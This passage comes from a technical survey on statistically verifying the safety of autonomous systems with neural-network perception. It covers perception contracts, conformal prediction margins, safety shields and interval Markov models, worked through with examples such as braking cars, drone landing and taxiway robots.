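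Partial conformance can still give a bound on system risk. The probability of at least one violation in a run is at most the sum of its per-frame violation probabilities, even if the frames are not independent. For 100 frames with a violation rate of 1%, the sum is 100%, which tells us nothing about the risk. A much lower violation rate would give a useful bound, but is hard to establish.

Suppose an engineer wants to be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1 in 100,000, and every sample so far has conformed. Hoeffding's inequality requires

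$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{2 \times (10^{-5})^2} \approx 15 \text{ billion}$$

samples. A camera that takes ten frames a second would need about 47 years to collect them. The inequality is so demanding because it has to hold for every possible violation rate, including rates near 50%, where samples vary most. When no violations have occurred, the exact binomial calculation, the same one that applied to TaxiNet's zero counts, needs far fewer samples:

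$$(1-10^{-5})^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so } n \approx 300{,}000$$

The camera could take 300,000 frames in about eight hours, but successive frames are not independent samples. A single violation would raise the requirement to about 474,000 samples. For the landing system, where 7.6% of the fitted samples violated the contract, collecting more data would only confirm that the rate is far too high. The designer would have to improve the network or find a controller that tolerates a larger set of estimates.

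These figures are for a single frame. Summing over frames, the violation rate must be 1 in 10 million per frame to keep the probability of any violation in a 100-frame run below 1 in 100,000. By the exact calculation, demonstrating that rate takes 30 million samples without a violation, which is the number of frames in 300,000 complete runs. Since 300,000 independent runs without a crash would establish the same bound on system risk directly, a contract does not reduce the data needed to demonstrate a very small risk.

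Checking a network's estimates against a perception contract lets engineers collect the images without putting a vehicle in danger, and it exposes errors that happened to do no harm. Astorga and colleagues describe a car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road. The network detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the car keeps heading towards the middle of the road. The car still meets the requirement behind the safety proof at low speed but would not at higher speeds, so a contract that covers the whole range of speeds excludes the estimate. A test that recorded only whether the slow car was safe would have missed the error.

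### Correcting estimates with an inverse contract

The permitted set depends on the vehicle's true state, which is unavailable during operation. An inverse contract maps an estimate to a set of true states that could have produced it, so controllers and runtime monitors can use it while the vehicle is moving.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) builds a perception contract for a real drone that lands on a small pad. A neural network trained on 5,000 measurements outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. If the ellipsoid fits inside the target area, the drone lands. Otherwise, it moves and measures again. The drone landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that treated every estimate as correct succeeded in one of ten.

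The main source of error was a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the drone. At the delay used in training, the pad lay outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. Sun and colleagues then increased the delay in four steps by changing a camera setting, without retraining. The failure rate rose at each step and reached 11.05%, which made the landing algorithm's guarantee much weaker even though the algorithm had not changed.

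*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses an inverse contract to make an existing driving system more cautious. In the simulations, a car follows another vehicle while keeping to its lane. For each state estimate, a second network generates a range of possible true states. The system passes the most dangerous one, such as the one with the shortest distance to the car ahead, to the controller. The car stays safe if the true state is always in the range and any command that is safe in the chosen state is also safe in the true one.

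The experiments covered 54 scenarios, one for each combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear skies and unsafe in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction restored safety in 33 of the 45. It made the car more cautious, but journeys took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

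Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to non-conformance, because the true states in their logs fell outside the predicted range. This is probably only part of the explanation. The range contained the true state in 91.2% of cases on test data, so the successful runs very likely included violations too. Success also depended on the controller. The correction restored safety in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering method, in 12 with another and in only 6 with the third. Some controllers seem to recover from violations that would make others crash, and the contract's proof does not account for this.

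### Fixed error bounds in control theory

An older approach from control theory assumes that the perception error has a fixed maximum size. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) writes the estimate as the true value plus an error, so a safety proof needs only a bound on the error. Sun and colleagues describe how Dean and others designed controllers on this basis, first for linear systems and later with measurement-robust barrier functions. A barrier function is zero or positive in safe states, and the controller may only give commands that keep it from becoming negative. The measurement-robust version adds a margin so that each allowed command is safe for every true state within the error bound of the estimate. If the bound holds, every run is safe and no probabilities are needed. For a neural network,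 however, the bound has to come from a finite set of images, so it needs the same evidence as conformance. A bound wide enough for the worst image may also leave the controller with no allowed command.

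## Conformal prediction in a control loop

Conformal prediction replaces the fixed error bound with a margin that the errors may exceed with a chosen probability, such as 10%. It does not require a model of how the errors arise.

### The margin and its proof

Suppose the braking car's network estimates the distance to the obstacle in metres. An engineer takes $n$ calibration cases and scores each one by the size of its error, $s_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$, where $y_i$ is the true distance and $\hat{y}_i$ is the estimate. The engineer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as the margin $q$ the score at rank

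$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of an error larger than $q$. If $q$ is 2 metres and the network outputs 30 metres, the interval for the true distance runs from 28 to 32 metres. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this procedure split conformal prediction because it splits the labelled data into a training part and a calibration part.

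The proof that it works takes only a few lines. Add the unknown score of the new case to the $n$ known ones, and suppose that no two scores are equal. If the $n+1$ cases are exchangeable, shuffling them changes nothing, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It is within the margin exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower. Therefore

$$\Pr(s_{\text{new}} \le q) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

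Equal scores can only raise this probability. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is the 90th smallest error, and the new error falls within it for 90 of its 100 equally likely ranks. With $n = 100$, the 90th smallest error would cover a new case with probability 90/101, or 89.1%, so the extra 1 in the formula raises the margin to the 91st.

The proof does not depend on the network's accuracy. A network that output random distances would also get a valid margin, but the margin would be too wide to be useful. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) states that the usefulness of the result depends largely on the choice of score.

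The number of calibration cases limits how small $\alpha$ can be. If $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, the required rank is higher than $n$ and the margin is infinite. A finite margin that fails only once in 100,000 cases therefore requires at least 99,999 calibration cases, and with exactly that many it equals the largest error among them.

### Average coverage and the calibration set in hand

The 90% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets. If the 90th smallest error in the engineer's set is unusually small, the actual coverage stays below 90% as long as the engineer uses that margin.

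If the cases are independent, the distribution of this realised coverage has an exact formula. Replace each score by the probability that a new score would be no larger. These probabilities behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the one that belongs to the margin is the realised coverage. It is therefore the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers, which follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is

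$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{101}} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a coverage below 90%, and about 6% give one below 85%. Exchangeability alone is enough for the average guarantee but not for this distribution.

An engineer who wants a guarantee for their own calibration set can use a higher-ranked error as the margin. With the 95th smallest of the 99 errors, coverage is at least 90% for about 97% of calibration sets. More data also helps. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which usually keeps the realised coverage between 88% and 92%.

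The difference is larger for rare failures. With 99,999 calibration cases, the margin fails once in 100,000 new cases on average, but 37% of calibration sets produce a margin that fails more often than that. Reducing the 37% to 5% takes about 300,000 cases, so conformal prediction needs as much data as it took to demonstrate the same violation rate for a perception contract.

### From a margin to a safe plan

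A margin protects the car only if the controller acts on it. When the interval runs from 28 to 32 metres, the car must brake as though the obstacle were 28 metres away. If the true distance is in the interval, the obstacle is at least 28 metres away, so the car stops in time.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply this idea to a robot that moves among pedestrians. Their margins cover errors in a network's predictions of where people will walk, but the argument is the same for errors in reading a camera image. Let $p$ be the robot's planned position, $\hat{Y}$ a pedestrian's predicted position, $Y$ the true one and $C$ the margin. To keep a distance of at least $d$, the planner considers only positions at least $d + C$ from $\hat{Y}$. If the prediction error is no larger than $C$, then

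$$\|p-Y\| \ge \|p-\hat{Y}\| - \|Y-\hat{Y}\| \ge (d+C) - C = d$$

The robot can therefore come too close only if a prediction error exceeds its margin, and calibration limits how often that happens. The bound holds only if the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step and the robot's movements do not change how the pedestrians walk. The second condition is doubtful when the robot comes near them.

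The bound holds whether the robot plans once at the start or replans at every step. Replanning allows smaller margins because the robot has to rely only on predictions for the next step. In 500 simulated runs, replanning reduced the average penalty on speed, and indirectly on distance, from 414 to 367.

When some situations are harder than others, a margin of constant width is wider than it needs to be in the easy ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a score that divides each error by an estimate of how large errors usually are for similar inputs. This makes the margin wide where the network tends to be inaccurate and narrow elsewhere, while average coverage stays the same.

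Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, trained a small network to set the margin from features such as the width of a passage. They tested it on simulated robots whose lidar missed glass, whose view was partly blocked and whose position estimates drifted. With a constant margin, 87.8% of runs succeeded and paths were 12.2% longer than without a margin. The adaptive margin raised the success rate to 91.5% and cut the extra path length to 4.5%. Because Kumar and colleagues calibrated on individual waypoints, their coverage guarantee does not extend to a whole path.

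### Runs of many steps

Successive steps within a run are not exchangeable, so the engineer can treat each whole run as one calibration case. Runs are exchangeable if each is drawn independently from the same conditions. The errors at each step across the calibration runs give a margin for that step in a new run. For the new run to be safe, the margins must hold at every step.

One way to ensure this is to add up the risks of the separate steps with a union bound, as for violations of a perception contract. To keep the risk over $T$ steps below $\delta$, the engineer allows each step a risk of $\delta/T$. With 99 calibration runs and an accepted risk of 10%, a run of five steps allows 2% per step, so each margin is the 98th smallest of 99 errors instead of the 90th. A run of ten steps must use the largest error as the margin at every step, and for eleven steps there is no finite margin.

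The union bound counts a run in which five margins fail as five failures, and errors tend to cluster in difficult runs, so the margins are wider than necessary. For 20 steps and a target of 95%, Lindemann and colleagues found that all the margins held in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6%.

They also tested their planner on a simulated car at a crossing with four pedestrians. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs, where the theory allowed five. This was not a strict test. Each run had 60 steps, but they had only 1,500 calibration runs and computed margins for 30 steps. They also used the smallest of several computed margins for each prediction horizon, and let the planner violate a margin when it had no other plan.

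Some systems use one-step margins without any guarantee for the whole run. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) controlled the throttle of a simulated F-16 using a margin with only 70% coverage per step. At that level, the union bound gives no guarantee beyond three steps, because four 30% risks add up to more than 100%. Yet under strong disturbances, the aircraft met its speed requirement in 19 of 20 runs, versus 12 of 20 for the same controller without the safeguard. The calibration data came from undisturbed flight, so the one-step coverage was not guaranteed either. The 20 runs are therefore empirical evidence, much like the 30 safe landings with a perception contract.

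Another approach gives the whole run a single score. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the score is the largest weighted error in the run:

$$R = \max(w_1 s_1, w_2 s_2, \ldots, w_T s_T)$$

If $R$ is at most $q$, the error at every step $t$ is at most $q/w_t$. A single calibration therefore covers the whole run without a union bound. With 99 runs and an accepted risk of 10%, $q$ is again the 90th smallest score, whether the run has five steps or fifty.

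The weights matter because predictions further ahead have larger errors. With equal weights, the errors at the last step would set the margin for every step. Cleaveland and colleagues chose the weights to make the margins small, using calibration runs that they then left out of the calibration itself. Reusing them would have broken exchangeability. These are the averages over 100 trials, with a target of 95%:

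| Share of runs in which every margin held | Union bound | One score per run |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian positions, 20 steps | 99.45% | 95.58% |
| F-16 altitude, 25 steps | 99.3% | 95.3% |

The single score gave smaller margins in both cases, though computing its weights uses some of the calibration data. In the F-16 test, using 400 of the 1,000 calibration runs for the weights instead of 100 made the margins slightly smaller, but coverage varied more between trials because fewer runs remained for calibration.

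### Which wrong models the method tolerates

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, so its ranking argument still holds when errors are skewed or include rare, very large values. Fitting a normal distribution to such errors could set the margin far too low. Sampling error does not invalidate the average guarantee either, because that guarantee already averages over calibration sets.

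Using one score per run also avoids any assumption about how errors persist from frame to frame. If a single cause hides the obstacle from the braking car in all five frames, the scores include this failure as often as it occurs in the calibration runs.

The method assumes exchangeability, under which a new score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. This no longer holds if the controller takes the car into situations that were rare in the calibration runs, or if the weather changes, and coverage can then fall. Calibrating over whole environments can help with some of these changes. Adaptive methods adjust the margin during operation, but Cleaveland and colleagues consider the long-run guarantees of these methods too weak for safety-critical uses.

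Engineers can also break the assumption before deployment. If they use the calibration cases to choose the more accurate of two networks, and then calibrate that network on the same cases, its errors tend to be smaller on those cases than on new ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee then no longer holds.

Even when cases are exchangeable, coverage is an average over situations. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population split into groups of 90% and 10%, where a method that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one has 90% coverage. Similarly, if a tenth of the frames come from night driving, a margin with 90% coverage could hold in every daytime frame and fail in every night-time one.

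Calibrating day and night separately gives each its own coverage guarantee, but each then needs at least nine calibration cases for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

### A safety shield for imperfect perception

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with model checking in a shield, a component that removes unsafe actions from the controller's choices. The shield was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that follows the centre line of a taxiway. The test uses the same five strips and three heading bands as the TaxiNet study, which give 15 states.

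The first step ignores perception errors. For every state and action, PRISM computes the probability that the robot will fail within a five-step horizon if it takes that action, assuming that it sees perfectly and afterwards acts to minimize this probability. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most a chosen limit $\lambda$. Failure remains possible even with perfect vision because the robot carries out a steering command correctly only 90% of the time.

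Conformal prediction then replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible states. For a classifier, a suitable score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The set contains every answer whose score is within the margin. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. Suppose the set includes both heading straight and heading right. A right turn might be acceptable if the robot is heading straight, but it would exceed the heading limit if the robot is already heading right, so the shield forbids it.

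Sometimes the shield forbids every action. If the set includes a state in which the robot is in the leftmost strip and heading left, only a right turn can keep it on the taxiway. If the set also includes a state in which the robot is heading right, the shield forbids that turn as well. Scarbro and colleagues call this being "stuck". A real system would then have to take another image, stop or call a human operator.

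The proved guarantee covers only a robot with perfect perception. Each permitted action then leads to a safe state with probability at least $1-\lambda$, so the probability of failing within $m$ steps is at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^m$$

The proof assumes that the robot starts in a state with a permitted action and never gets stuck. Even then, the bound is weak at the limits used in the experiments ($\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3). At 0.1, the strictest limit, the bound is 41% over five steps and 96% over 30. A bound of 1 in 100,000 over 30 steps would require $\lambda$ to be about 1 in 3 million.

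Scarbro and colleagues wanted to show that, under imperfect perception, an action the shield permits is acceptable in the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They could not prove this because the proof needs the calibration images to be exchangeable with those the robot sees in operation. Their calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, whereas a robot controlled by the shield visits some positions more often than others. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this and a guarantee for whole runs to future work. Even if the single-step guarantee held with 99.5% coverage, the prediction set could still miss the true state at some step in up to 15% of 30-step runs, by the union bound.

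The evaluation therefore relied on model checking. The researchers used 15% of 5,500 images for calibration and another 15% for testing. They counted how often each true state produced each set of possible states in the test images, which averaged only about 55 per state. PRISM used these frequencies to compute outcomes over up to 30 steps. As in the TaxiNet analysis, the results depend on a measured perception error model and on the assumption that errors are drawn from it independently.

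The ordinary shield, used for comparison, relied on the network's single estimate and never got stuck. Conformal sets generally reduced the probability of failure. With 95% coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and was more likely to complete its run than with the ordinary shield. With 99% and 99.5% coverage, the sets were larger and the robot was very likely to get stuck. It failed less often but also completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield. Part of the apparent gain in safety came from runs that ended before the robot could fail. Lowering $\lambda$ had a similar effect, because the shield then permitted fewer actions in each state and more sets left the robot with no permitted action.

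## What happens when the error rates are misestimated

Model checking, perception contracts and conformal prediction all start from errors measured on a finite set of images, and the measured rate can be wrong. In the braking example, the team believes the network misses the obstacle in 10% of frames. The effect of a mistake in that figure depends on how many misses it takes to cause a crash.

### How an error in the rate passes through the loop

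If a single miss causes a crash, the risk in each frame equals the miss rate $q$. Over $m$ such frames the risk is $1-(1-q)^m$, which is close to $mq$ when $mq$ is small. Doubling $q$ then roughly doubles the risk.

If a crash takes $n$ successive misses, and misses are independent, the risk is $R = q^n$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dR}{R} = n\,\frac{dq}{q}$$

so a small relative error in the rate becomes a relative error about $n$ times as large in the risk. With five frames, a true rate of 11% instead of 10% raises the risk by 61%. A true rate of 20% multiplies it by $2^5$, or 32.

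Two braking systems can have the same computed risk of 1 in 100,000 but respond differently to estimation errors. The first has a single decisive frame and a network that misses one obstacle in 100,000. The second has five decisive frames and the ordinary network. If both true miss rates are twice the estimates, the risks are 2 and 32 in 100,000. If they are four times the estimates, the risks are 4 and 1,024 in 100,000. Repeated chances to detect the obstacle lower the risk, but they also make it more sensitive to errors in the estimated miss rate.

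The effect is similar when a system requires several detections instead of one. Pai's warning system must detect a no-entry sign in at least six of 12 images. At a miss rate of 10%, it fails about a quarter as often as the safety assessment allows. It reaches the allowed failure rate at a miss rate of about 12.4%, and at 20% it fails about 390 times in 100,000.

### How far off a measured rate can be

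Suppose the team got its 10% from 50 independent frames with five misses. A Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with such a count. Its upper end is the rate at which five or fewer misses would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which five or more would. For $k$ misses in $n$ frames, Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, write the two ends as

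$$\text{BetaInv}\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\, k,\, n-k+1\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{BetaInv}\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\, k+1,\, n-k\right)$$

Here BetaInv gives the point below which a Beta distribution has the stated probability, and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. They prefer this interval to narrower alternatives because its coverage never falls below the stated level, however small the sample.

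For each of three samples with a measured rate of 10%, the last column raises both ends of the interval to the fifth power.

| Misses | Frames | 95% interval for the miss rate | Risk over five frames, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 3.3% to 21.8% | 0.004 to 49 |
| 50 | 500 | 7.5% to 13.0% | 0.24 to 3.7 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 9.2% to 10.9% | 0.65 to 1.5 |

With 50 frames, the risk could be as high as 49 times the baseline or as low as 1 in 25 million. Even an ordinary sample can produce a large error in the estimated risk. If the true miss rate is 10%, a quarter of 50-frame samples contain three misses or fewer. A team that found three misses would estimate the rate at 6% and the risk at about a thirteenth of its true value.

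The risk is still far easier to check for a system with five chances to detect something than for a system with one. If the team wants the upper end of the interval for the risk to be no more than twice the estimate, it needs fewer than 2,000 independent frames for the five-frame system. It needs about 800,000 for the system with a single decisive frame, because it has to see around eight misses, and they occur once in 100,000 frames. The five-frame system needs fewer frames only because its risk is calculated by multiplying the five miss rates, which is wrong if misses tend to occur together.

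### A bound for any loop

Few real loops reduce to a product of five numbers. A more general bound requires only a limit on how far the model's transition probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose that, from every state, the total variation distance between the true and the modelled distribution of the next state is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the true risk $R_T$ over $T$ steps and the computed risk $\hat{R}_T$ satisfy

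$$|R_T - \hat{R}_T| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon$$

To prove this, we can run the true chain and the model side by side from the same state. Their next-state distributions share at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their probability, so we can draw the two moves jointly and make them match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The chains therefore stay in the same state as each other for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. In those runs, either both chains fail or neither does, so the two risks differ by at most the probability of the remaining runs.

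Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a version that also covers continuous states and any requirement that can be decided within $T$ steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, obtain the same formula by tracking how much two distributions overlap. They point out that the usual proofs in reinforcement learning add a new error at every step, until the total error exceeds the total probability.

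The error that enters this bound is at most the error in the confusion matrix. If a row of the matrix is within $\varepsilon$ of the true row, the resulting distribution of the next state is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution. It may be closer, because several estimates can lead to the same command.

Bian and Abate also show that no smaller bound holds for every system. In their example, one chain stays in its starting state forever, and the other moves to a marked state with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. A model behaves like the first chain when a fatal error never occurred in the data. An error with a true rate of 0.14% can easily go unseen in a sample the size of TaxiNet's. If such an error were fatal, the model would give a risk over 30 steps of zero, while the true risk would be 4.1%.

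The bound is far too pessimistic for loops that recover from errors. If the braking car's true miss rate is 20% and the model uses 10%, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the bound allows the true and computed risks to differ by up to 41 percentage points over five frames. They actually differ by 0.031 percentage points. The proof treats the outcomes as different once the chains separate, although a car that misses the obstacle once can still detect it in the next frame. To use this bound to show that the risk is within 1 in 100,000 of the computed value, the team would have to know the miss rate to within 2 in a million, which would take about 86 billion independent frames.

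### Which rate matters most

A sensitivity analysis uses the structure of the particular system. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (Su and Rosenblum, 2013) computes a condition number $\kappa$ for each uncertain distribution in a Markov chain. A small change of size $\Delta$ in the distribution shifts the final probability by at most about $\kappa\Delta$.

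One of their examples closely resembles the braking car. A device joining a network picks an address and sends up to four messages to check whether another device already has it. It wrongly keeps an occupied address only if all four messages go unanswered. They assume a 20% chance of picking an occupied address and a 25% chance of losing each message or its reply, which makes the probability of a conflict about 0.098%. The condition number predicted changes in this probability well as long as the loss rate changed by no more than about 0.3 percentage points.

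A linear estimate is less accurate for larger changes. If the loss rate doubles to 50%, the condition number predicts a conflict probability of 0.49%, but the exact result is 1.54%. For the braking car, the derivative at a 10% miss rate predicts a risk of 6 in 100,000 at 20%, but the true risk is 32 in 100,000. When repeated chances protect a system, risk rises faster than linearly with the miss rate, so the linear estimate is too low when the miss rate is worse than expected.

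Derivatives are a better guide to which data to collect. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, consider a vehicle that may slip on five types of terrain. Its expected journey takes 25.51 steps with the estimated slip probabilities and 21.62 with the true ones. The result is most sensitive to the fourth terrain, but they already have 60 samples from it and only 12 from the first. One more sample from the first terrain should lower their upper bound on the expected number of steps by about 2.74, compared with 0.07 for the fourth. More samples from the third terrain would not help, because the vehicle's route never crosses it. A perception team could use the same calculation to find which true states need more labelled images.

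### Interval Markov decision processes

An engineer can also build the uncertainty into the model. In an interval Markov decision process, each transition probability can take any value within an interval, and the analysis assumes the worst case for every open choice. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool for learning such models from data. It treats them as a special case of robust Markov decision processes, where each state-action pair has a set of possible transition distributions instead of one.

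The calculation works backwards from failure, as it does for an ordinary Markov chain, but takes the worst permitted distribution at each step. With the action fixed by the controller,

$$r_n(s) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, r_{n-1}(s')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s)$ contains every distribution whose entries lie within their intervals and add up to 1. To find the worst one, a program gives each next state its lowest permitted probability and then distributes what is left, starting with the most dangerous state. Suppose the interval is 0–2% for a crash, 4–20% for drifting towards the edge of the road and 70–95% for staying on course. The worst distribution is 2%, 20% and 78%. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives the lowest possible risk, so the final result is also an interval.

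For the braking car with 50 calibration frames, the worst case is a miss rate of 21.8% in every frame, which gives the 49 in 100,000 from the table. Now suppose the miss rate depends on distance, the five frames fall into five distance ranges, and the team has 50 images with five misses for each range. To be 95% confident that all five intervals contain the true miss rates, the team needs 99% confidence in each one. This raises the upper end of each interval to 25.8% and the bound to 114 in 100,000.

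The worst case may use a different rate at every step, so the bound also covers a miss rate that drifts within its interval during a run. It still assumes that each frame's error is independent of earlier errors, given the state.

Intervals can also allow for errors that never appeared in the data. TaxiNet never misread left as right in 2,101 images, but Scarbro and Mangal's formulas would still give that error's probability an interval from 0 to 0.18%. The algorithms that Cleaveland and colleagues use cannot take such an interval, because they require each interval either to be exactly zero or to exclude zero. A modeller using them must therefore treat the error as impossible or give it a small positive lower limit.

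### Variation within a bin

A Clopper-Pearson interval covers the average error rate over a bin, a range of true states that the model treats as one. This average can hide large differences between states in the bin. Bian and Abate construct a group of states in which each state behaves almost exactly like its neighbours, yet the system is certain to reach a marked state from one end of the group and never reaches it from the other. An analysis that used only the probability of entering the group would miss this difference.

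The artificial detector that Cleaveland and colleagues used for the braking car shows the same problem in a milder form. It detects the obstacle with probability 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. The average over a bin from 30 to 40 metres is about 50%, and collecting more data from the bin would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

Their method deals with sampling error and within-bin variation separately. They first divide the distances into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of images. They then compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin. For an overall confidence of $1-\alpha$ with $N$ bins, each interval needs a confidence of $1-\alpha/N$. Finally, they fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the detection rate as a function of distance. If $LR(x)$ is the height of the curve at distance $x$, the estimated variation within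 bin $s$ is

$$\delta_s = \max_{x \in s} LR(x) - \min_{x \in s} LR(x)$$

The interval for the bin is widened by $\delta_s$ at both ends, because the average could lie anywhere between the bin's lowest and highest rates. For the 30-to-40-metre bin, $\delta_s$ is about 24.5 percentage points, so a sampling interval of 48% to 52% would become 23.5% to 76.5%, while the true rates run from 38% to 62%.

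Their theorem mainly assumes that the model of the controller and the dynamics includes everything the real car could do, and that $\delta_s$ is at least as large as the true variation in every bin. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the data, the true probability of safety lies in the interval that the model checker computes. The proof starts from the fact that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the sampling intervals contain their bins' averages. Enlarging these intervals by $\delta_s$ covers every point in every bin, and the worst-case calculation covers every combination of rates within the enlarged intervals.

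Nobody has proved the premise about $\delta_s$. Cleaveland and colleagues say that in practice it means some logistic curve describes the true detection rates. They report that this largely held in their case studies and leave the theory to future work. A logistic curve in one variable either only rises or only falls. If a network performed badly only in a narrow band, say between 20 and 22 metres, the fitted curve would miss the drop, and $\delta_s$ would be too small there.

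A known limit on how quickly the detection rate changes with distance would make a fitted curve unnecessary. If the rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points per metre, the interval for a 2-metre bin would need to be enlarged by 5 points. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this kind of limit for a system's dynamics, and notes that the resulting overestimate may include transitions that never occur in the sampled data. Such a limit would be another unproved assumption for a neural network in real traffic.

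### Testing the models on a braking car

Cleaveland and colleagues first tested the method with the artificial detector, whose true rates follow a logistic curve by design. They compared the computed intervals for the probability of safety with the share of simulated runs that were safe. The full method's interval contained this share for every bin width they tried. Without the enlargement, the interval contained it only when the bins were very small. The interval still contained the share when they used only 70% of the enlargement, so this example didn't need all of it.

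They then used a YOLO11 object detector in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure detection rates, they drove towards it 500 times at 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away, which produced 181,000 perception samples. In the separate braking tests, the car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so its true probability of safety was between 30% and 38%, with 95% confidence. They built four kinds of model from the same perception data:

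| Model of the detector | Did its interval contain the true probability of safety? |
|---|---|
| Measured rates as point estimates | Never |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals without enlargement | Only with small bins |
| Logistic curve with its own confidence intervals | Not with small bins |
| Full method | With every bin width |

Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain why the point estimates failed. A 5-metre bin would hold about 4,400 samples, enough to measure a rate to within 1.5 percentage points if the samples were independent. But they came from only 500 runs, so they were probably not independent. When the bins were wide, variation within them must also have contributed. The detector may also have behaved differently in front of a car that was moving faster and braking.

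The full method's success doesn't establish the premise about $\delta_s$, because intervals wide enough to absorb variation within bins can also absorb errors from sources that the theorem ignores. The CARLA test also compared the results for every bin width with the same true value, which came from one obstacle, one starting distance and one starting speed. The test shows that point estimates can mislead even with a large data set, but it is much weaker evidence that the enlarged intervals would hold in other scenarios.

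### The price of wide intervals

An interval from 0% to 100% would also have contained the true probability of safety every time. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are "quite conservative" for wide bins and leave tightening them to future work.

Narrower bins need less enlargement, but each contains fewer images, which makes its sampling interval wider. Suppose a team has 20,000 independent frames spread evenly over 100 metres, and the detection rate changes by 2.5 percentage points per metre, as the artificial detector's does around 35 metres. With 95% confidence for each bin and a detection rate near 50%, the margins on each side of the measured rate are:

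| Bin width | Frames per bin | Sampling error | Enlargement | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 metres | 50 | 13.9 points | 0.6 points | 14.5 points |
| 1.25 metres | 250 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points | 9.3 points |
| 5 metres | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 12.5 points | 15.6 points |

The best bin width is about 1.25 metres. In practice it would be somewhat larger, because using more bins requires higher confidence in each interval and makes the model slower to check.

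Collecting more data reduces the total margin slowly. With 100 times as many frames, the sampling error in a fixed bin falls by a factor of 10. But the team would also have to use narrower bins to reduce the enlargement, so the total margin falls by a factor of only 4.6. If the detection rate also varied with speed and light, the team would need bins in three dimensions, and the margin would fall by a factor of about 2.5.

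For rare accidents, enlarging the interval can by itself push the bound well above the true risk. Suppose the miss rate in a bin varies between 5% and 15%, with an average of 10%. Even with unlimited data, the enlarged interval would reach 20%, and the bound for five successive misses would be 32 in 100,000. If the miss rate were 15% in all five frames, the true risk would be 7.6 in 100,000. A system could therefore fail verification even if its true risk were well below the target.

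Using the intervals in a controller during operation causes more interruptions. Scarbro and Mangal developed a shield that calculates the probability of each true state from all the observations so far. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability for every set of error rates within the intervals. In one of their examples, the probability that the system is in state A is between 40% and 60%, and the only other state is B. The system then receives an observation that has a probability of 70–90% in state A and 20–40% in state B, so the probability of state A becomes 54–87%. If an action is safe only in state A and the threshold is 60%, the shield blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would calculate 73% and permit the action.

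They tested the shields on a simulated version of TaxiNet, with 200 runs of 20 steps in each condition. They set each shield's threshold to the value that gave the fewest failures. In half of the conditions, they drew the true error rates at random from within the intervals. In the other half, they searched the intervals for the rates that would cause the most failures.

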